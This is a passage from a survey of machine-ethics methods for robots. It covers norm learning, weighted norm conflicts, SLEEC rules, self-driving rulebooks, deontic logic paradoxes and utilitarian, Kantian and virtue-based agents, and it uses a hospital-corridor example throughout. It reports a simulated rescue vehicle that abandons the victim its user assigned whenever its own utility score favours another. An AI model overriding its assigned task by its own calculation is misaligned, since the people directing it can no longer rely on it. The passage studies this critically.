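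Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone will not produce a norm-competent robot. They recommend a hybrid design, in which the robot starts with norms that researchers have identified for its role and community and then revises them. They concede that some people around the robot will teach it badly and that a few will try to corrupt it. Children face the same problem, and Malle and colleagues trust communities to make up for some teachers' failings. A hospital might prefer to control who can change the robot's norms.

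### Teaching norms: the Brown University method

In 2020 a group at Brown University turned the hybrid into a procedure with four stages, using a nurse's assistant robot as the example. First, researchers identify the norms for the robot's role from training materials, hospital manuals, interviews and experiments like those with the pictured scenes. These norms form a starting norm base, which the group imagines as a cube with contexts along one side, actions along another and deontic operators along the third. Most combinations stay empty because most actions are irrelevant in most contexts. Second, engineers put the norm base into a planning program that is not yet connected to a robot body.

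In the third stage, the program plays a norm-learning game with people from the community. A teacher might tell it that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take Ms Jones's medication to her room. The program proposes a sequence of actions, and the teacher corrects it. Malle and colleagues distinguish three mistakes:

- **Wrong context.** The program confuses two situations, such as a patient who is alone and one who has a visitor. The teacher names the right one and perhaps points out how to recognise it.
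- **Missing norm.** The teacher adds one, for instance that the robot must ask for the chief physician's permission when it collects pain medication.
- **Wrong force.** The program enters because the door is open, when announcing itself first matters more. The teacher says which action has priority, and the program keeps both but changes their strengths.

The fourth stage repeats implementation and evaluation with fewer simplifications. The program begins to recognise contexts from photos and videos, and the game moves into virtual reality, where teachers watch a simulated robot in a hospital hallway. The physical robot goes to work only once the simulated robot reliably obeys its norms. The game is especially useful for teaching prohibitions, because the program can propose a terrible action and learn from the reaction without harming anyone. But people think of prohibitions less readily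 than prescriptions, so they may well teach too few unless the game prompts them.

The paper reports experimental results only for the first stage of the method, in which 80 people listed norms for scenes and 100 judged whether norms applied. It leaves a full test of the robot model to future work.

Later work tested parts of the teaching stage. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal on a grid of 50 coloured cells while avoiding prohibited ones. The teachers, which were also programs, could instruct the agent by giving the correct action or evaluate it by scoring what it had done.

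The agents' performance depended heavily on how teachers scored them. When teachers judged the long-term prospects of the agent's whole policy, agents that planned far ahead reached the goal but committed many violations, while short-sighted agents committed few but rarely reached it. When teachers judged only the latest action, far-sighted agents reached the goal with few violations. Among mixtures of instruction and evaluation, 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the agent reach its goal.

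Human teachers also mix the methods, but unlike these programs, they don't do so at random. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), people who had to choose one method tended to instruct the robot when it made an error and evaluate it when it succeeded. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) found that the choice also depends on the robot's overall progress and on how much people have come to trust it. The choice of method is therefore evidence of how the robot is doing. For example, if a nurse stops scoring the robot and starts telling it what to do, it has probably just made a mistake.

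These experiments did not test the norm base. Hsiung and colleagues' agent learned one number for each colour of cell and stored nothing that marks a cell as prohibited. By the standard of the 2019 paper, it learned to behave as if it had norms. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) also treats a set of norms as a reward function. However, the robot's teachers could speed up learning by saying which rooms were acceptable instead of guiding it through each one.

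Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* represents norms in deontic terms. Its agent learns from expert demonstrations which actions may be obligatory or permitted in a given state. It must then take the obligatory ones, which leaves it much less to learn by trial and error. However, if the expert always walks on the left, the agent cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether doing so is an obligation.

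### When norms conflict

Suppose the robot must answer the visitor now and must also keep moving, but cannot do both. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, such a conflict makes everything obligatory, even throwing away the medicines. This is known as normative explosion. Logicians can prevent it only by giving up or weakening some principle that otherwise looks self-evident. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) use a logical calculus whose conclusions can be revised in light of later information, and they prove that it resolves conflicts between norms. They designed it for norms that begin to conflict because people add exceptions or change their minds.

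In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) instead calculate the penalty each violation would incur. They write every norm in linear temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always", "at some point" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Don't interrupt" becomes "while a person is talking, do not talk until that person has stopped". *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) gives three reasons for preferring logic to a reward: it can express more complicated timing, people can read it, and a norm can carry over to a new environment with the same basic vocabulary.

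Each norm also has a weight. At every time step, the robot chooses a physical action and, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm means treating that moment as if it did not count towards the norm, at a cost equal to the norm's weight. The total is

cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of all norms suspended at step t),

where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1 and makes later violations count for less. A norm that stays suspended incurs its cost again at every step, so long violations cost more than short ones. The robot plans in a Markov decision process, the same arrangement of states, actions and chance that reinforcement learning uses, except that here it knows all the probabilities in advance. It searches for the policy with the lowest expected cost. As events unfold, it also reconsiders which past moments to count as suspended, so an unlucky turn does not leave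 it stuck with an outdated interpretation.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested weighted norms on a simulated vacuum cleaner. It had four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not get damaged (200), do not injure people or let them be injured (40,000), and do not talk to people while they are speaking (5). The discount factor was 0.99.

With only the cleaning norm, the robot cannot succeed, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It cleans for as long as it can, then suspends the norm to recharge, since a flat battery would mean suspending it forever. If a puddle would damage it, the robot waits three steps for the water to evaporate, which incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 instead of 200. Broken glass doesn't go away, and the person has a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room at each step. Ignoring the glass therefore carries a penalty of at least 5,001,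 so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage.

In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Interrupting has an expected penalty of about 4, and leaving the glass on the floor forever has a penalty of 100. The total of 104 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and then leaves the glass where it is.

This last result depends heavily on the discount factor. A permanent violation of the cleaning norm carries a total penalty of only 100 because γ is 0.99. If γ were 0.999, with everything else unchanged, the penalty would be 1,000 and the robot would sacrifice itself to clean the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They also consider using the average penalty per step over an unlimited time, but then no temporary violation would matter at all.

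The method has practical limits too. Somebody must supply the norms and weights, the robot must know how likely every outcome is, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, each physical action has 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend, and with twenty it has more than a million. Loading only the norms for the current context would greatly reduce the computation, and Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest something similar for future work.

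### The corridor in numbers

A simplified version of this calculation, without chance or discounting, shows how a robot could use graded norms to decide the case of the visitor and the trolley. All the numbers are invented. "Keep the passage clear" has the value 0.95 and "answer when addressed" has the value 0.75. A norm's strength is twice the distance of its value from 0.5, so something merely permitted has strength 0 and something fully required or forbidden has strength 1. The strength is therefore 0.9 for the passage and 0.5 for answering. The penalty for a violation is the norm's strength times the number of seconds the violation lasts.

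| What the robot does | Violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stops where it is and answers for 10 seconds | Blocks the passage for 10 s | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Drives on and ignores the visitor for 10 seconds | Leaves the visitor unanswered for 10 s | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Takes 2 seconds to move aside, then answers | Both, for 2 s | (0.9 + 0.5) × 2 = 2.8 |

The robot moves aside, violating both norms but only briefly. A design that allowed it to violate just one norm would have ruled out this option.

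The result does not depend on very exact strengths. Moving aside beats ignoring the visitor as long as the passage norm is less than four times as strong as the answering norm, and here it is 1.8 times as strong. But if visitors mattered less on the ward and "answer when addressed" had the value 0.6, the ratio would be 4.5. Ignoring the visitor would then be better, with a penalty of 2 compared with 2.2 for moving aside. A designer therefore needs to know how many times stronger one norm is than another, but Malle's studies of graded terms reliably establish only which is stronger.

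The table also leaves out the medicines. The Brown group proposes treating efficiency as one more norm, weighed on the same scale as politeness, with a mild strength of, for example, 0.3. If each second of delay violates this norm, the 12 seconds needed to move aside and answer add 3.6 to that option's violation score, bringing it to 6.4. Driving on causes no delay and its score stays at 5, so the robot now ignores the visitor. The robot's choice changes once efficiency has a strength above about 0.18, and nobody on the ward could be expected to judge that difference by intuition. It would be wiser to show staff what the robot does at several settings and let them choose.

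A scale that stops at 1 also can't separate serious violations far enough from minor ones. Blocking the passage for two seconds gets a penalty of 1.8, more than the penalty for one second of the most strictly forbidden act. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by weighting injury 8,000 times as heavily as interrupting someone, but they chose those weights themselves, and no rating scale from 1 to 11 could have produced them. The Brown group suggests a threshold of force at which the robot must consult a supervisor before it trades one norm off against another. For a few prohibitions, such as the one against running into a patient, a hard constraint would probably be better.

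## Explicit rules and codified ethical theories

Some designers govern all of a robot's behaviour with explicit rules, such as a hard constraint against running into a patient. Others program in an ethical theory. Neither kind of robot has to keep estimates of prevalence or normative demand.

### Asimov's laws in a real robot

The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under these rules, a robot may not injure people or let them come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that prohibition, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of these duties.

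The laws give odd guidance in the hospital corridor. Nobody is about to be injured, so the robot mainly has to obey orders. If the visitor says "Stop and tell me where the X-ray department is", the robot has an order to stop in front of the trolley and an older order to deliver medicines, and the laws don't rank orders. If the visitor only asks a polite question, the laws don't require an answer.

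Vanderelst and Winfield nevertheless put the laws into a small humanoid robot in 2018. According to Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), they added a "consequence engine" to the robot's ordinary control program. Every few seconds the engine simulates the robot's planned action to predict what will happen to the robot and the people around it. Predicted harm to a person gets the largest negative score, disobedience a smaller one and damage to the robot the smallest. If the predicted outcome is bad enough, the engine interrupts the plan and sets a new goal.

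Asimov's laws are worded as rules, but the robot that follows them calculates consequences. It must not let people come to harm, so it has to predict what will happen if it does nothing, and a list of forbidden movements would not have been enough. Nallur calls the result extremely fragile, since one typing error in the scores could reverse the robot's priorities. Nallur also reports that researchers generally consider the laws unsuitable for actual use.

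### Modules that block or replace an action

A simpler module checks each action the robot's planner proposes against a list of rules and approves it only if it breaks none of them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" of this kind to keep armed robots within the laws of war. Those laws require that the harm from an attack be proportionate to its military purpose, and Nallur doubted that any known governor could assess that. A rule helps only if the robot can tell when its condition holds, which is much easier for a rule such as "Do not stop within five metres of a patient trolley, except at the wall".

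However, a module that only rejects actions would stop the robot from blocking the trolley but wouldn't make it answer the visitor. Many recent systems therefore use rules that also require actions, called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Each has a trigger, a response and a series of "unless" clauses. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot that must open the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it explains why it won't. A further clause makes it open them anyway if the user is highly distressed.

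In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through a rehabilitation programme. One rule covers exercise sessions. If the patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks through its screen how they are and what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

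A separate program watches the robot, works out which clause applies and makes the robot carry it out. In simulation and on a real robot, it enforced the rules with negligible delay, and engineers could add or remove rules easily. These tests don't show that the rules are good. For example, the clause about physical problems applies only after the robot has encouraged the patient to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot wouldn't call a nurse whenever someone was merely unmotivated, though a nurse might well prefer a different order. The robot's ordinary program handles severe problems.

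Engineers can also use the rules to train a robot before it starts work. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistive robot trained on situations labelled as satisfying or violating a rule, such as an emergency call after a fall with or without the user's assent. Engineers then use the same rules to monitor the robot while it runs.

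### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A self-driving car needs many more rules and often can't satisfy them all. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the company nuTonomy dealt with this. Each rule is a function that scores every possible course of events. The score is zero if the car complies fully, and it rises with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the time the car spends above the limit, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible.

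A rulebook ranks these rules. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. Suppose the car must either hit an obstacle or cross a double line. The rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car crosses the line.

Under a strict ranking of rules, no amount of line-crossing could outweigh a collision. With the weighted norms of Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner, enough small violations can outweigh a large one. Strict ranking protects the most important rules, but it also means that a tiny improvement on a high-ranked rule justifies any sacrifice of a lower one. Designers can avoid this by giving two rules the same rank and adding up their weighted violations. They can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, so that each manufacturer decides between them.

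The ranking of rules can greatly change what a robot does. In one experiment, a car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when its planning program detected two vehicles that had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead. Both were moving slowly toward it, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault than to avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane, even though it would crash at a higher speed.

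Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability after an informed public discussion, rather than leaving them to engineers. The experiment supports this view, because a company has an interest in a car that avoids blame.

Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rare cases such as "do not scare farm animals". nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) cites this work for the claim that adapting a car to one locality takes nearly 200 rules, but the original estimate was for a whole rulebook. Adapting the rulebook to another place should take fewer, since its designers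 wanted to start from an international set and add local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

### Checking rules in advance

Engineers can check explicit rules for mistakes before a robot interacts with people. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that searches a set of SLEEC rules for several kinds of mistake. A rule may be impossible to trigger without breaking another rule. Two rules may conflict only in a particular situation. A rule may be redundant, or the whole set may be insufficient, so that a robot could obey every rule and still do something the designers wanted to prevent.

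Conflicts between rules are easy to miss when they arise only in particular situations. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example from a care robot. Two of its rules conflict when the robot assesses the risk as high but the user has told it to stop monitoring their vital signs, asked for privacy, and not consented to escalation. In the corridor, "stop and answer when a visitor asks you something" and "move to the wall when a trolley approaches" both seem sensible, but they conflict when a visitor asks a question as a trolley approaches. A designer who learns of such a conflict beforehand has time to decide which rule should give way.

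Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property. In model checking, engineers describe the system and its surroundings as a set of states with possible steps between them, and a program checks whether the property holds in every possible sequence of steps. Nallur reports that Dennis and colleagues used this method in 2016 for an autonomous aircraft that might have no acceptable plan. They checked that it would always choose a plan that raised the fewest ethical concerns.

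The proof applies to the model, and Nallur objects that this method assumes the designers have foreseen the context. If the engineers' model of a hospital omits a lift that opens onto the corridor, they may prove that the robot never blocks a trolley, but it may still block one that comes out of the lift. However, engineers can give such a proof only for a requirement that someone has written down, so rules have an advantage over numbers that a robot has learned from examples.

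Rules can also make behaviour easier to trace. Each of De Sanctis and colleagues' rules has an identifier, so an engineer who finds the robot waiting silently beside a patient can look up the rule responsible. The patient's family can also complain to whoever approved that rule. But a designer can enforce a rule by removing the forbidden action from the robot's options. Bench-Capon (2019) points out in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* that such a robot has no record of the rule.

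### A contradiction from four reasonable statements

Checking rules by computer requires translating them into logic, and the translation can go wrong even for rules that look harmless. Suppose a patient is asleep and the delivery robot ought to stay out of the room. If it stays out, it ought to keep silent, because an announcement from the corridor would wake the patient needlessly. If it goes in, it ought to announce itself to avoid startling anyone. The robot goes in because of a fault in its map.

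Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when someone has violated another duty, are common. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses the example of a robot that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to see that someone orders more medicine. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds several such obligations in EU law. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that they cause problems for standard deontic logic.

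In this logic, Op means "it ought to be that p", which is true if p holds in every ideal situation. Two of its principles matter here:

- **K:** if O(p → q) and Op, then Oq. If it ought to be that p leads to q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- **D:** Op and O¬p are never both true. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Let *e* stand for "the robot enters" and *a* for "the robot announces itself", so that ¬*a* means that it keeps silent. The case then becomes:

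1. O¬e: the robot ought to stay out.
2. O(¬e → ¬a): it ought to be that if the robot stays out, it keeps silent.
3. e → Oa: if the robot enters, it ought to announce itself.
4. e: the robot enters.

The contradiction takes three more steps:

5. O¬a, from lines 1 and 2 by principle K. The robot ought to keep silent.
6. Oa, from lines 3 and 4 by ordinary logic. The robot ought to announce itself.
7. Oa and O¬a are both true, which principle D rules out.

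The story is consistent, so the problem must be in the logic or the translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through an example with the same structure, involving a broken promise and an apology, and explains why the obvious fixes fail.

One repair is to drop principle D, but the robot then has two opposite duties, which cause the normative explosion described earlier. Another is to translate the duty to announce as O(e → a), by analogy with the duty of silence. But O(e → a) follows from "the robot ought to stay out" alone, and so does "it ought to be that if the robot enters, it steals the medicines". Translating the duty of silence as ¬e → O¬a fails in a similar way, because that statement is automatically true once the robot has entered, whatever duty its second half contains.

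Conditional deontic logics avoid the contradiction by treating "a is obligatory given e" as a single expression, O(a/e). It is true if the robot announces itself in the best of the situations in which it enters, even though these are not the best situations overall. The four possible situations might rank as follows:

| Rank | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Stays out and keeps silent |
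| 2 | Stays out but makes an announcement |
| 3 | Enters and announces itself |
| 4 (worst) | Enters silently |

The best situation overall is one in which the robot stays out. Silence is better than an announcement if the robot stays out, but worse if it enters. The duties are consistent with one another and with the fact that the robot enters.

Under this solution, however, the logic can no longer conclude that the robot ought to announce itself now from "the robot has entered" and "it ought to announce itself given that it enters". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes a common compromise, which allows the conclusion only once the condition is true and nobody can change it. A robot that can still turn back at the door ought to stay out and keep silent, but once it is inside, it ought to announce itself. Without this restriction, a robot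 that had not yet broken a rule could treat its future violation as a reason for a new duty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, solutions that rely on time have a problem because some contrary-to-duty obligations require an action before the violation. For example, politeness usually requires knocking before going in, but at that moment the robot can still turn back, so a duty to knock would never take effect.

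In defeasible logics, further facts can instead replace one conclusion with another. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires every derived obligation to be consistent with the facts. Since the robot has entered, a duty to stay out is inconsistent with the facts, so neither it nor the duty of silence that depends on it is derived, and only the duty to announce remains. A designer who wants the robot to report its mistake would presumably have to record the violation separately. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) similarly treats norms as constraints that other considerations can pre-empt.

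Engineers avoid the problem in much the same way when they write rules such as "keep silent, unless you are in the room, in which case announce yourself". An "unless" clause covers only the exceptions its author thought of, a limitation discussed in a later section.

### A utilitarian calculation

A codified theory is supposed to cover cases that no list of rules includes, but it isn't always clear which theory a system applies. For their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist sort the systems by ethical theory, and after several rounds the three still could not agree on four of the papers.

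Utilitarianism, on which an action is right if it produces the most good overall, is the easiest theory to recognise in a program because it needs a formula. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle that scores situations by

U = 100 × (people rescued) + 50 × (people on board) − 100 × (people dead) − hazard exposure − time.

The user assigns the vehicle one of five victims. If the vehicle comes near another victim, it calculates what U would be after picking that person up, and diverts if U would be higher. In 1,000 random scenarios where driving through hazard zones took no extra time, a vehicle that ignored everyone but the assigned victim always saved that victim. The utilitarian vehicle saved the assigned victim in only 63% of cases, and a version that also obeyed a rule against hazard zones did so in 51%.

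A utilitarian might not object, since the formula gives the assigned victim no special importance. But a "dutiful" vehicle, which obeyed the hazard rule and diverted only if it could still save the assigned victim, did better even by the utilitarian standard, rescuing 1.54 people on average, compared with 1.36 for the version that obeyed the rule but not the promise. The utilitarian versions probably did badly because they looked ahead only as far as the next pick-up. A vehicle that calculated to the end of the mission might have kept the promise because doing so saved more people, so the experiment is stronger evidence against short-sighted calculation than against utilitarianism.

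The corridor example also shows that it is difficult to decide what to count. Suppose a designer counts the seconds each person loses and triples them for the patient on the trolley, using invented numbers. Without directions, the visitor wanders for 300 seconds. If the robot stops where it is for 10 seconds to answer, the porter loses 10 seconds, the patient's 10 count as 30, and each person waiting for medicines loses 10. If the robot takes 2 seconds to pull in before answering, the visitor and porter lose 2 seconds each, the patient's 2 count as 6, and each person waiting loses 12.

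| What the robot does | 4 people waiting for medicines | 20 people waiting for medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 300 | 300 |
| Stops in the middle and answers | 40 + 4 × 10 = 80 | 40 + 20 × 10 = 240 |
| Pulls in, then answers | 10 + 4 × 12 = 58 | 10 + 20 × 12 = 250 |

The robot pulls in when four people are waiting but blocks the patient when twenty are, because two seconds saved for each of the twenty add up to more than the porter and patient lose. Most people would find this absurd. A utilitarian can reply that nobody is worse off for getting a tablet two seconds late, and that the designer should have counted welfare instead of seconds. This is a good reply, but the theory does not specify how to measure welfare in a corridor, so the designer has to decide how to do it.

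### A Kantian test

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to act on. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) turn a version of this idea into a test that a program could apply. The test applies to an action plan, which pairs an action with the agent's reasons for it. A plan passes this generalisation test if the agent can rationally believe that it is possible for the reasons to still apply to the agent, and for the agent to still carry out the action, when everyone with the same reasons does the same thing.

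In their example, someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security and the thief could no longer get away with it. One of the reasons would be false, so the plan fails. Similarly, an ambulance driver might use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, because it makes the trip faster. If all ambulance drivers did so, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens, and using them would no longer make trips faster.

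The test needs both a principle from ethics and answers to empirical questions, such as whether shops would install security or drivers would ignore sirens. Kim and colleagues propose using machine learning and surveys to answer these questions.

They add two more tests. An action must respect autonomy, which means it can't be inconsistent with other people's ethical plans unless they have given informed consent. Pulling someone back from the path of a car they haven't noticed respects their autonomy, because they planned to cross only if no car was coming. An action must also produce at least as much utility as any other action that passes the generalisation and autonomy tests.

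Kim and colleagues also apply the autonomy test to a driver who must brake hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian while another car follows closely behind. Not braking fails the test because it is inconsistent with whatever the pedestrian was planning to do. Braking passes because the car behind might avoid a crash, "even if this is improbable", so the driver should brake. The verdict is sensible, but the test takes no account of how likely a crash is or how many people are in the car behind.

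In the corridor, the result depends on how the designer describes the robot's reasons. Suppose the robot drives on because it would reach the ward sooner. If everyone ignored questions whenever that was quicker, the robot would still reach the ward sooner, so the plan passes. Now suppose the robot also drives on because someone else will help the visitor. If everyone reasoned like this, nobody would help, so the plan fails even though the behaviour is the same. Kim and colleagues say that a plan should list the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action, but a delivery robot has only the reasons that its designer gives it.

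Stopping in front of the trolley could fail for a similar reason. Suppose the robot stops there because this is the quickest way to answer and it can still reach the ward on time. If everyone adopted this plan, stationary staff and robots would fill the corridors, and the robot would no longer arrive on time. The autonomy test is less help because a ten-second wait delays the porter but doesn't prevent delivery of the patient, so the two plans are consistent. If the designer leaves punctuality out of the robot's reasons, stopping passes both tests, and the robot has to decide by utility, which brings back the difficulties of counting seconds.

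### Duties learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a machine to weigh several duties without having to specify how themselves. Their early system used principles of biomedical ethics to advise health workers. Nallur gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, perhaps without understanding the consequences. The program advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, but the nurse is free to ignore the advice. The system was a proof of concept, and nobody tested it with real users.

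The Andersons later applied the method to a robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur describe a version of this problem in which the resident postpones a reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker, which protects the resident's health but limits their autonomy. It can also just log the missed dose, or remind the resident again.

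The method scores each option by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, such as preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In each training case, ethicists say which of two options is right. The program then looks for a principle, based on the differences between the two options' scores, that gives the ethicists' answer in every case.

For example, suppose that missing a heart drug is dangerous, so reporting a missed dose scores 4 points higher than another reminder on preventing harm and 1 point lower on autonomy. The ethicists choose to report. For a mild painkiller, reporting scores no higher on preventing harm and still 1 point lower on autonomy, and they choose another reminder. From these two invented cases, the program might infer that the robot should report when reporting scores at least 3 points higher on preventing harm. It might equally have inferred a threshold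 of 2 points, and only a case between these two cases would show which threshold is right.

This robot learns only from people who have thought about the question, rather than from whatever people on a ward do, and it produces a principle that others can read and criticise. Kim and colleagues doubt the teachers, however, citing research in which professional ethicists' judgements about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. They add that evaluating the training cases requires some independent principle. A readable principle makes such errors easier to find. People also assign the scores, so much of the weighing is already done when someone decides that a report reduces autonomy by one point instead of three.

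### How much each theory leaves to the designer

Bench-Capon compares agents built on three families of ethical theory using the same problem, taken from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, an agent can work or play. In winter, an agent that played has no food and will die unless an agent that worked gives up its surplus, which the worker would otherwise enjoy at a feast. All the agents are meant only to behave ethically, so their designers do the moral thinking.

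A consequentialist agent needs a model of which actions lead to which states, a way to score those states, and a method for searching them, much like a chess program. Counting pleasure alone might favour play, or at least a short and merry life over a long, dull one. To conclude that the agent should work, Bench-Capon has to bring in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food before enjoyment. The model can also be wrong. If the grasshopper has a gun but the ant's model doesn't include guns, the ant will refuse to share and be shot.

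A deontological agent follows rules, and its designer can build it simply by deleting the forbidden actions from its options. In Bench-Capon's example, the rules forbid playing in summer and feeding anyone who did. Everyone works, and anyone who breaks the rule by playing starves, a punishment he admits is draconian. He also considers exceptions, such as taking turns to have a year off, but the designer has to anticipate them and describe the situation in enough detail for the agent to recognise when they apply.

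For virtue ethics he found few if any working systems, so he proposes one. Its designer ranks values or needs, and the agent weighs arguments for and against each action according to that ranking. Preferring one's own enjoyment to someone else's food is selfish, for example, and an ethical agent won't do it. The agent can also take in arguments that its designer never thought of. The grasshopper can tell the ant about the gun, and the ant can decide whether to believe it. (A later section discusses reasoning with stated values.)

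| Agent | What the designer must supply | Where Bench-Capon thinks it works best | What it can offer in its defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | A model of actions and outcomes, a scoring function and a search method | Large problems that are still well defined | Its model, its scores and what it expected others to do |
| Deontological | The rules and every exception | Small, well-defined problems | It obeyed the rules |
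| Virtue-based | A ranking of values or needs, and a way to judge evidence and risk | Ill-defined problems where others can supply information | The arguments it accepted and the preferences behind them |

The virtue-based agent seems best suited to a hospital corridor, where many situations are unforeseen and people can give the robot information. But the comparison rests on reasoning about a fable rather than tests of the three agents, and Bench-Capon concedes that his own proposal requires many more judgements about risks and whom to believe.

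His criticism of rules is also somewhat unfair. He objects that an agent whose forbidden actions have been deleted cannot break a rule when it should, like a motorist who hits a pedestrian because swerving would mean driving on the wrong side of the road. This is a fair criticism of deleting actions, but a car with a ranked rulebook would swerve if the other lane was clear, because avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane.

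### Local manners, and the case for standing apart from them

None of these systems would account for local customs, such as greeting everyone on one ward and keeping quiet after lunch on another. Ramanayake and Nallur argue that what people expect of a robot varies so much, even within one region, that no general set of rules or theory will fit everywhere, and that writing a new set for each place costs too much. A general rule such as "help those in distress" also doesn't specify how a robot's role differs from a porter's. A designer could write rules for every ward, but would have to find out what staff on each ward expect and keep the rules up to date, which is most of the work of building a norm-following robot.

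Explicit rules and ethical theories can partly account for local customs. Under nuTonomy's rulebooks, a car could learn from local data how much room to leave when passing an obstacle, within limits set by the top-ranked safety rules. An ethical theory can take local manners into account as facts. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who pulls out of a side street without waiting for a gap. This can be acceptable where other drivers expect it and make allowances, but elsewhere it risks an accident and fails the utility test. A robot could use the same test to decide to keep quiet after lunch, provided somebody had told it that patients on that ward sleep then.

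But a robot can treat manners as facts about the world without treating them as binding, and Kim and colleagues consider this a strength. They argue that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts about what people do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to hold a conversation from Twitter users. Some users tweeted racist and misogynistic remarks, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay could not have learned from those conversations that it should stop. If everyone on a ward talks down to elderly patients, a robot that learns only from the ward will learn to do the same, whereas a principle about respect, or a rule against talking down to patients, gives a reason to object.

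A robot that follows only its community's norms, or only values learned from its members' behaviour, has no independent standard for judging those norms or values. This supports keeping some rules or principles that the community cannot change, though it doesn't show that any particular ones are right. An explicit rule can condemn a bad custom only if its author had better judgment than the people who follow the custom, and authorities have also written rules that were worse than local practice. A utilitarian calculation can in principle condemn a custom that everyone accepts, but it can also approve of blocking a patient's trolley to save twenty people two seconds each, even though the staff of any ward would know this was wrong.

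## Values learned from human behaviour and feedback

Staff who would never hold up a patient to save two seconds may still be unable to say how much the patient's delay matters compared with a visitor's worry. Instead of asking them, a designer can have the robot infer a reward function from what people do or from their opinions of the robot's behaviour.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The machine knows the states, the actions, the probability of each transition and the discount factor γ. It also has some trajectories, which are records of what a demonstrator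 did in each state. It assumes that the demonstrator was trying to maximise

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

and it searches for a reward function R that makes the recorded behaviour the best available, or nearly so. It can then use R to work out a policy of its own.

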